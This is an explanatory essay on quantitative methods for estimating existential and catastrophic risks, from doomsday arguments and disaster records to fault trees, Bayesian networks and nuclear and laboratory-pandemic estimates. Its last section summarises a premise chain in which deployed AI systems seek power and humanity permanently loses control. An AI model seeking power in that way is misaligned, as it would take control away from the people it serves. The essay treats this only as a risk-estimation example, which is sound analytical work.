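A government office should first check whether it needs a probability at all. Baum argues that if an action would reduce a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He adds that decision-makers are often less interested in the numbers than in what they can learn from the analysis behind them. That favours fault trees and Bayesian networks, which let officials change one part of the modelled system and see how the probability of failure changes. The model has to represent the system accurately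 enough for the purpose, or it will give officials false confidence.

Before commissioning an estimate for a costly measure, the office can work out how accurate the estimate needs to be. Suppose a grain reserve costs $1 billion and the catastrophe it guards against would cause a loss that officials value at $10 trillion. The reserve is worth buying if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than 0.01 percentage points. If a toy model with generous error margins gives a reduction of 0.05 to 2 points, the office can buy the reserve without a better estimate. If the range is 0.001 to 0.1 points, the reserve may or may not be worth buying, and a more demanding method may be worth paying for.

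## Estimating from humanity's survival so far and from past disasters

The simplest estimates of existential risk use only humanity's age, or the number of people born so far, and the assumption that the present is not special. They use no facts about specific threats such as volcanoes, viruses or weapons. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the doomsday argument.

### Arguments from humanity's place in history

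Gott (1993), an astrophysicist, set out one of the two main versions in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. Suppose a visitor arrives at a random moment in the life of something that will eventually end. There is a 95% chance that she arrives in the middle 95% of its life, after the first fortieth and before the last. If exactly one-fortieth has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past. If only one-fortieth remains, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. So, with 95% confidence:

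past ÷ 39 < future < past × 39

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, from which Gott estimated that it will last between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more. He noted that the implied total lifespan is similar to that of other species, since the average mammal species lasts about two million years.

In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a test of the 95% rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared. The rule succeeded for 94.55% of them, with one case still open. It works well there because a single date falls early in some careers and late in others. Someone who knew the leaders' ages and election dates could still make much better predictions. The same reasoning gives a 100-year-old man an even chance of living to 200, which nobody who knows how long people live would accept. Gott argues that we have no such data on other intelligent species, so his estimate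 may be the best we can find.

In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) counts births instead of years. He pictures each inhabited planet as an urn and its people as balls, numbered in order of birth. Someone tips all the urns into one large urn and draws a ball numbered r. The ball's original urn must have held at least r balls, and the draw also favours arrangements with smaller urns. For example, 20 balls might have come from five urns of three and five urns of one, or from one urn of eleven and nine urns of one. The first arrangement has five balls numbered 3 and the second has only one, so drawing a 3 favours the first by five to one.

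Simpson assumes that the sizes of civilisations follow a power law, in which frequency varies as a fixed power of size. He also assigns a prior to the smallest possible size. The probability density for the total number of births, N, then falls as 1/N² above r, the number of births so far, which gives an even chance that more people will be born in future than have been born already. Simpson converts this result into a global catastrophic risk of about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century.

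Gott's rule gives only about 0.05% for the coming century, roughly 360 times less, although both calculations have the same form. If y units of history have passed, the chance that the end comes within the next x units is x ÷ (x + y). Gott measures history in years, so the chance is 100 ÷ 200,100. The other calculation uses births. With round figures of 100 billion births so far and 130 million a year from now on, the next century adds 13 billion, and the chance is 13 ÷ 113, or about 12%. The results differ because the population used to be so small, which makes a century much larger relative to humanity's past when measured in births than in years.

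Gott's assumption seems to fit births better than years. In the abstract of his paper, he asks readers to treat themselves as random intelligent observers, and a random person is more likely to live in a crowded century than a sparsely populated one. But converting a limit on births into a date requires assuming a birth rate. Another 100 billion births would take about 770 years at 130 million a year, and 7,700 years at a tenth of that rate.

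Critics also dispute the doomsday argument's basic reasoning. According to the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence is evidence for a universe with many observers. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated reading list, includes a proof that this assumption exactly cancels the argument's shift towards an early end. Simpson designed his version to avoid this cancellation. A universe can have a huge number of observers spread over many small civilisations, so evidence for more observers need not be evidence that our civilisation is larger. His 1/N² result for the risk still depends on his prior for the smallest civilisation.

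The estimate also depends on the starting point. Applied to the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons, Gott's rule gives a 56% chance that the nuclear age will end within a century, perhaps through disarmament. Simpson warns against choosing landmarks this way, because there is always a recent one to measure from, and it will always make the end look close.

These arguments can at most supply a prior, because their answer would be the same if every nuclear weapon disappeared tomorrow. Beard and colleagues say that the philosopher John Leslie and Willard Wells use them this way. But this prior is so uncertain that it takes a lot of evidence to narrow the estimate. Suppose a researcher finds evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming this century as if it is not. She would end up at 0.5% if she started from Gott's 0.05%, and at 69% if she started from Simpson's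 18%.

She also has to know which outcome the prior covers. Aird (2020) notes in a database of existential risk estimates that Beard and colleagues seem to treat Simpson's figure as a risk of extinction, although Simpson calls it a global catastrophic risk.

### The survival record

Under Gott's rule, humanity's 200,000 years of survival is evidence about every danger, including new ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the same record to set an upper limit on the risk from natural causes alone. They assume a constant extinction rate of μ per year, so the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt), where e is about 2.718.

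At a rate of one in 87,000 a year, a species has about a one-in-ten chance of lasting 200,000 years. At one in 14,000, the chance is about one in a million. At one in 100 million, survival is almost certain. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against the highest rates and weak evidence against moderate ones. An older starting date for humanity lowers the limits:

| Starting point | Years survived | Annual rate at which survival had a one-in-ten chance | Annual rate at which survival had a one-in-a-million chance |
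|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

These chances are likelihoods, meaning the probability of the record if a given rate is true. They do not imply a 90% chance that the true rate is below one in 87,000. An analyst would need a prior to conclude that. If she took hers from Gott's rule, she would already have used the 200,000 years and should not count them again.

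Survivorship could weaken the limits, because scientists can only study the record of a species that lasted long enough to produce scientists. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by adding a step that turns early humans into observers, such as the development of language or science. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, even if the step takes extremely long on average. With a high extinction rate, the few species that produced observers would mostly have done so early, so their observers would see a much shorter past than we do.

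The limits fail if observers need a fixed period of, say, 195,000 years to develop, because every species with scientists would then have a long record of survival, whatever its extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but people in parts of Africa made them as early as 164,000 years ago. The timing of development varied by more than 100,000 years between regions, so it probably did not follow a fixed timetable.

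Other species provide a further check. Estimates of the background extinction rate for mammals go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which is a chance of about one in 560,000 that a given species dies out in any year. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Both rates are well within the limits implied by humanity's 200,000-year survival.

None of this puts an upper bound on the risk from new technology, because our ancestors did not face it. Applying the one-in-ten test to the 80 years since the first nuclear weapons would rule out only annual extinction rates above about 2.9%, equivalent to a 94% chance of extinction in a century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also cite President Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. At those odds, if only one nuclear war in a thousand led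 to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times the highest natural rate they consider credible.

Some hazards are only partly natural, such as a new disease that starts in wild animals but spreads by air travel. The record still helps, because anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease at one in 1,000 a year has to argue that modern conditions have made that risk at least 14 times higher.

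The limits also apply only to extinction. For most of the 200,000 years, people had no cities or states, so their survival is little evidence of whether a global civilisation could collapse permanently.

### How often disasters happen

An analyst can estimate the risk from a particular natural hazard by counting past events and dividing by the length of the record. Rowe and Beard report a study that counted about ten influenza pandemics in 250 years and so put the chance of another at 4% a year. The study describes its evidence as anecdotal.

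Counting supervolcanic eruptions is harder, because their deposits can erode or disappear under newer ones. Many volcanologists think Robert Decker's 1990 rate is too high, but later estimates also disagree with each other. For the average interval between eruptions that eject at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list a 2004 estimate of 1.1 million years and a 2018 estimate of 17,000 years. The chance of an eruption that large in the next century is about 0.009% on the first estimate and 0.6% on the second.

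A single source can also give a wide range. Rowe and Beard cite a 2008 article by Bethan Harris that gives a 1% chance of an eruption of the largest class within the next 460 to 7,200 years, or one eruption every 46,000 to 716,000 years on average. Tonn and Stiefel cite Harris for an annual probability of one in 50,000, which is close to the more frequent end of that range and doesn't show how much rarer such eruptions could be. The rates are so uncertain that it is hard to reject Decker's merely because it is higher than most others.

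If the 17,000-year interval is right, about twelve such eruptions have happened since *Homo sapiens* appeared, and people survived all of them. The largest eruption of the past two million years occurred 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it severely reduced the human population, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

This helps estimate P2, the chance that an eruption would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Humanity's survival of twelve such eruptions is good evidence that they do not usually cause extinction, but weaker evidence that the chance of extinction is tiny. If each eruption had an 18% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had about a one-in-ten chance of surviving all twelve.

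### How large disasters can get

A record may contain many small disasters and no existential ones. Analysts often estimate the probability of existential disasters from the smaller ones by assuming that the sizes of disasters follow a power law. If the tail exponent is α, disasters at least k times a given size are k^α times as rare as disasters of at least that size.

Suppose a disaster killing at least 1,000 people happens once a decade, so the annual chance is about 0.1. A disaster killing a billion would be a million times as large. With an exponent of 0.5, it is 1,000 times as rare (1,000,000^0.5), which gives an annual chance of one in 10,000. With an exponent of 0.8, it is about 63,000 times as rare, which gives a chance of about one in 630,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 63, although both use the same rate for the smaller disasters.

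Distinguishing an exponent of 0.5 from one of 0.8 would take a long record. At one event a decade, a century supplies only ten events. With ten events, an estimated exponent of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.2, so both values are within one standard error of the estimate.

The analyst may not even have the right kind of curve. Beard and colleagues note that one study of influenza assumes an exponential distribution of deaths, in which very large events become rare much more quickly. If disasters with more than 1,000 deaths exceed that threshold by 10,000 on average, the chance of a billion deaths on an exponential curve is effectively zero. A few moderate disasters may fit both curves reasonably well, so the choice between them depends largely on judgement about how such disasters grow.

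Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a power law to estimate the risk of extinction from terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons. As Rowe and Beard describe it, they assumed one attack a year and took a parameter of 0.5 from earlier research on terrorism. They used these to estimate the chance that an attack would kill more than five billion people. They then assumed that one in ten attacks of that size would eventually lead to extinction, which gave a risk of 1.4 in a million a year.

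This can be checked by hand. If every attack kills at least one person and the exponent is 0.5, the chance of more than five billion deaths is 1 ÷ √5,000,000,000, or about 14 in a million. One-tenth of that is 1.4 in a million. But Rowe and Beard describe the 0.5 as a ratio of likelihoods for each tenfold increase in deaths. That reading would give an answer about 85 times higher, so the published figure must treat 0.5 as an exponent.

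The result depends heavily on that exponent. Raising it to 0.6 would make the risk about nine times smaller. No terrorist attack with these weapons has killed even a million people, so there are no data on attacks near the size that matters.

For biological warfare, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the 97 wars between 1820 and 1997 and a parameter of 0.41, and again assumed that one in ten events with more than five billion deaths would lead to extinction. They estimated the annual risk at 0.5 in a million. The same hand calculation gives almost six in a million, so Rowe and Beard's summary probably leaves out a step, possibly an adjustment for the share of wars that would involve biological weapons.

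Research on solar storms has the same difficulty, even though a severe geomagnetic storm, the Carrington event, happened in 1859. A similar storm today could damage power grids. Pete Riley estimated the chance of another by assuming that storm severity follows a power law. Jeffrey Love, quoted by Beard and colleagues, compared his own result with Riley's and concluded that the probability is "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

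A simple calculation shows why he was so cautious. One storm in 160 years suggests about a 6% chance per decade, but with only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 29%. Data on smaller storms can narrow that range only if the analyst fits the right curve to them. She would still need to estimate how likely the loss of power is to lead to a permanent collapse.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

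Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the anthropic shadow, the effect of survivorship on the historical record, in a 2010 paper.

Suppose 1,000 planets each face a 50% chance of a huge impact, and civilisation survives one impact in ten. About 500 planets escape, and another 50 are hit but survive. Historians on only 50 of the 550 surviving planets, or 9%, will find an impact in their past. If they take 9% as the true chance, they will underestimate it by a factor of more than five. If civilisation instead survives nine impacts in ten, historians on 47% of the surviving planets will find one, which is close to the true 50%. The underestimate is therefore largest for the events most likely to destroy civilisation, which matter most for existential risk.

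The philosopher Teruji Thomas later criticised the claim that this effect biases estimates from the historical record. One reason to doubt the bias is that survival is itself evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 young civilisations, about 500 survived a 50% chance of annihilation and about 990 survived a 1% chance. A historian who initially finds the two chances equally plausible and counts her own planet's survival as evidence should therefore favour the lower one by about two to one. The chance that her planet survived and has no annihilation in its past equals the chance that no annihilation happened. An analyst who had never heard of the shadow would use the same number.

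Whether the record needs correcting therefore depends on whether an observer may count her own existence as evidence or must take it for granted. Philosophers disagree about a very similar question in the doomsday argument. An analyst can avoid some of the dispute by using evidence that does not depend on human survival. For example, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that most other great apes show no sharp fall in population around the time of the eruption 74,000 years ago.

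Even estimates based on indirect evidence of this kind can go wrong. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to argue that natural events destroy planets like ours at a rate of no more than one in a billion a year. From this, they put the risk that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth at no more than one in a trillion a year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that the first limit does not follow from their assumptions. It adds that the research they relied on showed only that the accelerator risk was less than a tenth of the natural risk, not less than a thousandth, so the second limit would be 100 times too low even if the first were right.

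### Changed conditions

Past frequencies are a good guide only while the causes stay the same. Beard and colleagues give two examples. The virologist Ron Fouchier argues that old records of laboratory accidents overstate the present danger because safety standards have improved. David Manheim notes that the record of natural pandemics may understate the present risk of pandemics, because people now travel widely, live in very large cities and keep animals in factory farms.

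Analysts can respond by using only recent data, but then they have fewer events to count. They can also keep the full record and adjust the rate, as Fouchier did, though the size of the adjustment is a judgement. Analysts who adjust the rate should publish both the original rate and the adjustment, so that readers who disagree with the adjustment can still use the original rate.

A pattern can also appear by chance when nothing has changed. At Parkfield in California, six earthquakes struck between 1857 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. Seismologists expected the next in 1988, but it came in 2004. The risk analyst Gordon Woo, cited by Rowe and Beard, argues that the earlier earthquakes could easily have struck in other years, and that seismologists who allowed for this would have been less confident in their forecast.

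### Near misses

Woo also recommends counting near misses. In his example of the asteroid with a 0.004 chance of striking in any year, an analyst whose century-long record contains no strikes can still count the asteroids that passed close by.

Suppose astronomers recorded 40 asteroids of that size passing within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre during the century. A circle ten times as wide as the Earth has 100 times the area, so about one in 100 of the asteroids that cross it should hit the planet, ignoring gravity. Forty passes therefore imply 0.4 strikes a century, or 0.004 a year. With 40 events, the standard error is about 16% of the estimate, which is far more precise than the analyst could be with a record of no strikes.

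The one-in-100 chance for asteroids comes from geometry, but nothing comparable exists for political crises. Rowe and Beard point out the resulting dilemma that leaving out near misses understates the risk, while including them requires subjective choices about what counts. If an aeroplane could miss a building by one metre or two, someone has to decide which distances count as near misses. Such choices can be strategic, as when Martin Hellman left some crises out of his estimate of the risk of nuclear war to avoid seeming alarmist.

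Safe outcomes are evidence as well. Suppose an analyst lists 20 nuclear close calls, none of which led to war. If each had an 11% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all 20 would be about one in ten. The list is good evidence against a chance much above 11% per close call, but it cannot distinguish 5% from 0.1%.

In 2013, Carl Lundgren used historical near misses and Bayesian reasoning to estimate that the first 66 years of the nuclear age had carried a 61% chance of nuclear war. At a constant rate, that is about 1.4% a year, or 76% over a century. On his estimate, the world had a 39% chance of avoiding nuclear war, so it was lucky, but not extraordinarily so.

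A much simpler calculation gives almost the same annual rate. If an analyst starts with a prior that treats every annual probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives a 1 in 68 chance, or about 1.5%, of a nuclear war in the year after 66 years without one. With no wars in the record, the choice of prior alone can halve the estimate. Another standard prior, which puts more weight on probabilities near 0% and 100%, gives about 0.75%.

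Lundgren's 61% is also the chance of a nuclear war of any kind, not of an existential catastrophe.

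## Multiplying steps and building causal models

Lundgren estimated the probability of war directly from a list of near misses. An analyst can also split the path to war into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the results. The early steps may have happened several times, which would give her some data on them even though nobody has seen the last one.

### A chain of four steps

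In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, published what seemed to him to be the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012), a handout for his students, explains the calculation step by step. He considered only a war that grows out of a crisis over Cuba.

| Step | Value | Where it comes from |
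|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis over Cuba | 0.06 a year | A count: three events in 50 years |
| The event leads to a crisis | 1/3 | A count: one of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis | 0.1 to 0.5 | Opinions of people involved in 1962, adjusted by Hellman |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 0.1 to 0.5 | Opinion |

Multiplying the low values gives 0.02% a year, and multiplying the high values gives 0.5%. At a constant annual rate, that is 2% to 39% over a century.

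The counts involve some judgement. Hellman's three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, which preceded the 1962 crisis, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to reimpose a naval blockade of Cuba, and the American missile defence system in Eastern Europe. Another analyst might list six events, but if only one became a crisis, she would still estimate one crisis in 50 years, because six events times one in six gives the same result as three times one in three.

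The number of crises counted affects the estimate. According to Rowe and Beard, the crises Hellman left out include the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Hellman says in the handout that he was working alone and kept to one trigger to simplify the analysis. If he had counted both as full crises, the rate would have been three in 50 years and the final range 0.06% to 1.5%. With only one crisis as evidence, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year, much wider than the 1% to 4% that Hellman thought arguable.

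For the third step, Hellman relied on what people said about the 1962 crisis. Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, which gave Hellman his high value. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put them at about 1%. Hellman rejected Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to the possibility of Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. The correction seems reasonable, but it raised the low end of the final range tenfold.

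The fourth step may count the same doubt twice. Kennedy did not say what kind of war he meant, and if he meant a full-scale nuclear war, his odds already cover both steps. Without the fourth step, the range would be 0.2% to 1% a year. Hellman recognised this but kept the step "to avoid being seen as alarmist".

In a short summary of the 2008 paper, Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it leaves out every cause of war except a Cuban crisis. The range is a lower bound only if his figures for the Cuban route are not too high. With Bundy's 1% and a one-in-ten chance of escalation, the risk from that route is 0.002% a year, a tenth of Hellman's lowest figure.

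He wanted to persuade scientists to study deterrence thoroughly, which did not require much accuracy. He argued that even a risk of 0.02% a year was like living among 200 nuclear power plants, each with a one-in-a-million annual chance of catastrophic failure. His estimate is a much weaker basis for a forecast, such as his 2011 restatement of it as a 10% risk of nuclear war in the next century.

### Combining ranges

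Hellman multiplied the low ends of his ranges for the last two steps, then the high ends, and got a combined range of 0.01 to 0.25. The true value is at one end of that range only if both inputs are at the same extreme, which is less likely than either being extreme alone. Beard and colleagues therefore warn that multiplying ranges this way overstates the uncertainty.

To do better, an analyst has to say how likely the values within each range are. One option is a log-uniform distribution, under which a value is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.2 and 0.4, because each interval spans a factor of two. She then draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the draws are independent, 90% of the products fall between about 0.017 and 0.15. With a crisis rate of 2% a year, the corresponding range for the risk of war is 0.03%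 to 0.3% a year.

Part of that narrowing comes from switching from a full range to a 90% interval, but the problem remains if she uses 90% intervals throughout. Each input has a 90% chance of being between 0.108 and 0.461. Multiplying the endpoints gives 0.012 to 0.21, which contains 99% of the products. With four inputs like these, the interval would contain about 99.99% of the products, but she would still call it a 90% interval.

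All this assumes that errors in the two inputs are unrelated. Hellman's two inputs are judgements by the same person about the same crisis, so if he was too pessimistic about the first use of a nuclear weapon, he was probably also too pessimistic about escalation. In the extreme case, the two inputs always have the same value. The 90% interval is then 0.012 to 0.21, the same interval she gets by multiplying the end points of the two 90% intervals. The average product also rises, from 0.062 to 0.075.

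The steps can also depend on one another, so each probability in a chain has to be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. Suppose half of all crises are well managed, with a 10% chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon and then a 10% chance of escalation. The other half are badly managed, with a 50% chance of each. An analyst who averages each step separately gets 30% and 30%, which multiply to 9%. But a crisis in which someone has already used a nuclear weapon is probably a badly managed one, so the chance of escalation after first use is 43%. The correct probability for the two steps together is 13%, the average of 1% for well-managed crises and 25% for badly managed ones.

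### Two answers to one laboratory question

Estimates can differ enormously even when the chain has only two steps. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that research on transmissible forms of avian influenza would start a pandemic. The two steps were a laboratory worker catching the virus and the infection then spreading widely. Ron Fouchier used the same steps in 2015. Rowe and Beard give the inputs to both calculations, which are easiest to compare as risks per full-time worker per year.

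| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker catches the virus | 1 in 100 | Less than 1 in 10 million | 100,000 |
| The infection spreads | 5% to 60% | Less than 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Both | 0.05% to 0.6% | 0.25 to 3 in a trillion | 2 billion |

Beard and colleagues describe the two estimates as more than seven orders of magnitude apart, apparently because they compare Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure per laboratory with Fouchier's highest figure per worker. When both estimates are per worker, the gap is more than nine orders of magnitude, and the two inputs contribute almost equally to it.

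Lipsitch and Inglesby took the infection rate from accident records. One American institute had reported three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. Another set of records listed four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They estimated the chance of wide spread from models of how an infected worker might pass on the virus.

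Fouchier started from their analysis and lowered the figures to account for safety measures in the laboratories that do this research. He wrote that he did not know how much safer one set of measures made the work, so he assumed a factor of at least ten. He also reasoned that a vaccine with 65% efficacy would leave a 35% chance of escape, so vaccination explains only a factor of about three in the second row of the table. The remaining factor of about 7,000 must come from other precautions. He concluded that an infection that spreads to others would occur far less often than once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe.

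More accident records of the same kind would not settle the dispute. With four infections, the 95% confidence interval for the rate covers a factor of about ten, which is tiny compared with a factor of two billion. The important questions are how much the safeguards help and whether they can all fail together.

Suppose a laboratory has five safeguards, each of which cuts the risk by a factor of ten. If they fail independently, together they cut it by a factor of 100,000. But suppose that 1% of the time, bad management or exhausted staff make all five useless. They then cut the risk by a factor of only about 100, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from that 1%. Fouchier is right that a laboratory with better safeguards should have a lower rate than the historical record shows. But an estimate of a few in a trillion requires almost perfect evidence that nothing can make the safeguards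 fail together, and it is far smaller than any plausible chance that the calculation has left something out.

Both estimates also give only the chance of a pandemic, which humanity would very probably survive. In their own model of this kind of research, Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance of an accidental pandemic from American laboratories. They doubled it to include deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to include the rest of the world. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, which gave a final risk of 1.6 to 80 in 100 million a year. They called the one in 10,000 a conservative guess. Someone who thinks it should be one in 100 would get a risk 100 times higher from the same laboratory figures.

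### Fault trees

A chain describes one route to disaster, but most disasters have several. An analyst can map them with a fault tree, which has the failure at the top and its possible causes below. She uses an "and" gate and multiplies the probabilities where every cause is necessary, and an "or" gate where any one is enough. If two independent causes have probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). For 10% and 20% this gives 28%, slightly less than their sum, because both might occur.

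*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applied this method to a war between the United States and Russia in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. *New Paper*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's announcement of the study, cites the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident as a case in which this came close to happening.

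A simplified tree with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. At the top is a launch on a false alarm within a year, and below it is an "or" gate with two branches:

- Outside a crisis, there is a 20% chance of a serious false alarm and a 0.05% chance that leaders respond to it by launching. The branch carries a risk of 0.01%.
- There is a 2% chance of a crisis, a 10% chance of a serious false alarm during it, and a 5% chance that leaders then launch. This branch also carries a risk of 0.01%.

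The total is 0.02%. Crises happen in only one year in 50 but account for half the risk, so an analyst who wants to reduce the risk should look closely at how leaders handle alarms during them. She can also use the tree to test a policy. If more warning time halved the chance of a launch in both branches, the total would fall to 0.01%.

Barrett and colleagues model the events in their tree as Poisson processes, which assume that events happen independently at a constant average rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made the same assumption for natural extinction. Data on false alarms are scarce. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) explain in their appendix and supplement that there is limited public information about how often officials in either country have met to assess a possible attack. They also allow for the possibility that leaders need less evidence in a crisis to treat an alarm as real.

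Their crisis rate comes from Hellman. According to Rowe and Beard, it follows a triangular distribution, in which the probability density rises in a straight line from zero at 0 crises a year to a peak at 0.02, then falls in a straight line to zero at 0.06. The peak is Hellman's one crisis in 50 years, and the upper limit is his three potential initiating events in the same period. The two studies therefore do not provide independent evidence about how often crises occur, even though one uses a much more detailed model.

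The more detailed model also gives a much wider range. Barrett and colleagues' 90% interval of 0.001% to 7% a year covers a factor of 7,000, while Hellman's range covers a factor of 25. Hellman's range is narrower partly because he left out some uncertainty. He used single values for his first two steps, although he had seen only one crisis, whereas Barrett and colleagues treated the crisis rate as uncertain. Their wider range therefore doesn't make theirs the worse estimate.

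The absence of an inadvertent nuclear war so far gives some reason to doubt the top of the interval. Barrett and colleagues assume that the warning systems and launch procedures in their model had been in place for about 37 years. If the risk had been 7% every year, the chance of avoiding an inadvertent war over that period would have been about 7%.

The structure of the tree can be useful even when the total is this uncertain. According to GCRI, the researchers found that keeping each country's nuclear submarines further from the other's border reduced the risk of inadvertent war in the model, as did lowering the forces' alert level part of the time. A tree for inadvertent war cannot show whether these policies make deliberate war more likely. GCRI adds that analysts should study the policies' effects on other risks, including deliberate nuclear war, before recommending them.

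A fault tree covers only the pathways that the analyst includes. A RAND report uses simple fault trees for three pathways to an inadvertent nuclear conflict. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, widened the model to other ways a nuclear war could start, and collected 60 historical incidents to help estimate the probabilities. An analyst also has to decide where to stop tracing causes, because every cause has causes of its own. Rowe and Beard suggest stopping at the causes that a policy could change.

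### Bayesian networks

In the invented tree, the crisis affects both the false alarm and the leaders' response. An analyst can write out each case by hand when there are two branches, but not when there are 20 related causes, and a standard fault tree that treats those causes as independent will give the wrong answer. A Bayesian network represents these dependencies with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

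The following network has three variables and again uses invented numbers. International tension affects both the chance of a serious false alarm and the chance that leaders launch in response. The analyst thinks 10% of years are tense.

| | Calm year | Tense year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious false alarm | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of a launch if there is an alarm | 0.01% | 2% |

The chance of a launch in any year is 0.9 × 10% × 0.01% plus 0.1 × 30% × 2%, or about 0.061%. Without the arrows from tension, the analyst would multiply the average chance of an alarm, 12%, by the average chance of a launch after one, 0.21%. That gives 0.025%, less than half the correct figure, because alarms are more common in tense years, when each one is also more likely to lead to a launch.

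An analyst can also use the network to reason backwards, from events to their causes. Suppose a serious false alarm happens, nobody launches, and she cannot observe tension directly. Before the alarm, she thought there was a 10% chance that the year was tense. Alarms are three times as likely in tense years, so Bayes' theorem raises this to about 25%. If tense years tend to continue and she carries the 25% forward, her estimate for the following year more than doubles, from 0.061% to 0.15%, even though the alarm ended safely. She can trace the increase through the conditional tables.

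In a network, an incident can be weak or strong evidence, depending on how much more likely it is when the danger is high than when it is low. This is an advantage over counting near misses, where someone has to decide whether each incident counts. Beard and colleagues see networks as a way to use near misses and other tenuous sources without treating them all alike. The US National Academies also point to Bayesian approaches with conditional probabilities when there are few statistics on nuclear risks.

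The weakness of this method is that the answer depends on the starting probabilities. If the analyst had started by assuming that 2% of years are tense, her first estimate would have been 0.013%. If she had assumed 30%, it would have been 0.18%, about 14 times higher. After the false alarm, the two estimates would have been 0.035% and 0.34%, still about ten times apart. It would take many more false alarms to bring them close together, and serious ones are rare.

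Networks also need a lot of numbers. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows, one for each combination. Experts can rarely judge that many cases, so the modeller has to simplify the relationships or leave some causes out.

Beard and colleagues cite research showing that fault trees can be converted into Bayesian networks, so an analyst can start with a tree and add dependencies as she learns about them. As an example of a network for a lesser catastrophe, they cite a model of flooding in China by Li and colleagues, who took the initial probabilities from experts or other models. Because floods recur, researchers can test such a network against actual floods. A network for human extinction would have the same structure, but nobody could test its final step.

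### A chain of premises about artificial intelligence

With no record of AI catastrophes, some researchers have built chains and trees from judgement alone. Barrett and Baum's 2016 model of a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI, for example, has six conditions, all of which must hold. The best-known chain, in Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), has six premises. The report, written for a project of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

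| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
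| This grows until humanity permanently loses control of its future | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate subjective and highly unstable, gave a range of 0.1% to 40%, and later raised the figure to more than 10%.

In a discussion of the draft, Rob Bensinger argued that 5% was far too low. He thought such a catastrophe looked like the natural result of current trends, and 95% confidence that it would not happen seemed hard to justify. He suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into so many stages that the product of their probabilities becomes small whatever the event is.

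Arithmetic partly supports this worry. Six stages at 80% each multiply to 26%, but at 70% each they multiply to 12%. Someone slightly too reluctant to give high probabilities will therefore reach a final estimate that is much too low. This could easily happen if she doesn't fully imagine that the earlier stages have already occurred. If Carlsmith's figures were all ten percentage points higher, with the last one capped at 100%, the product would be 13%. If they were all ten points lower, it would be 1.6%. He could make the same small mistake at every stage, just as Hellman could be too pessimistic twice about the same crisis.

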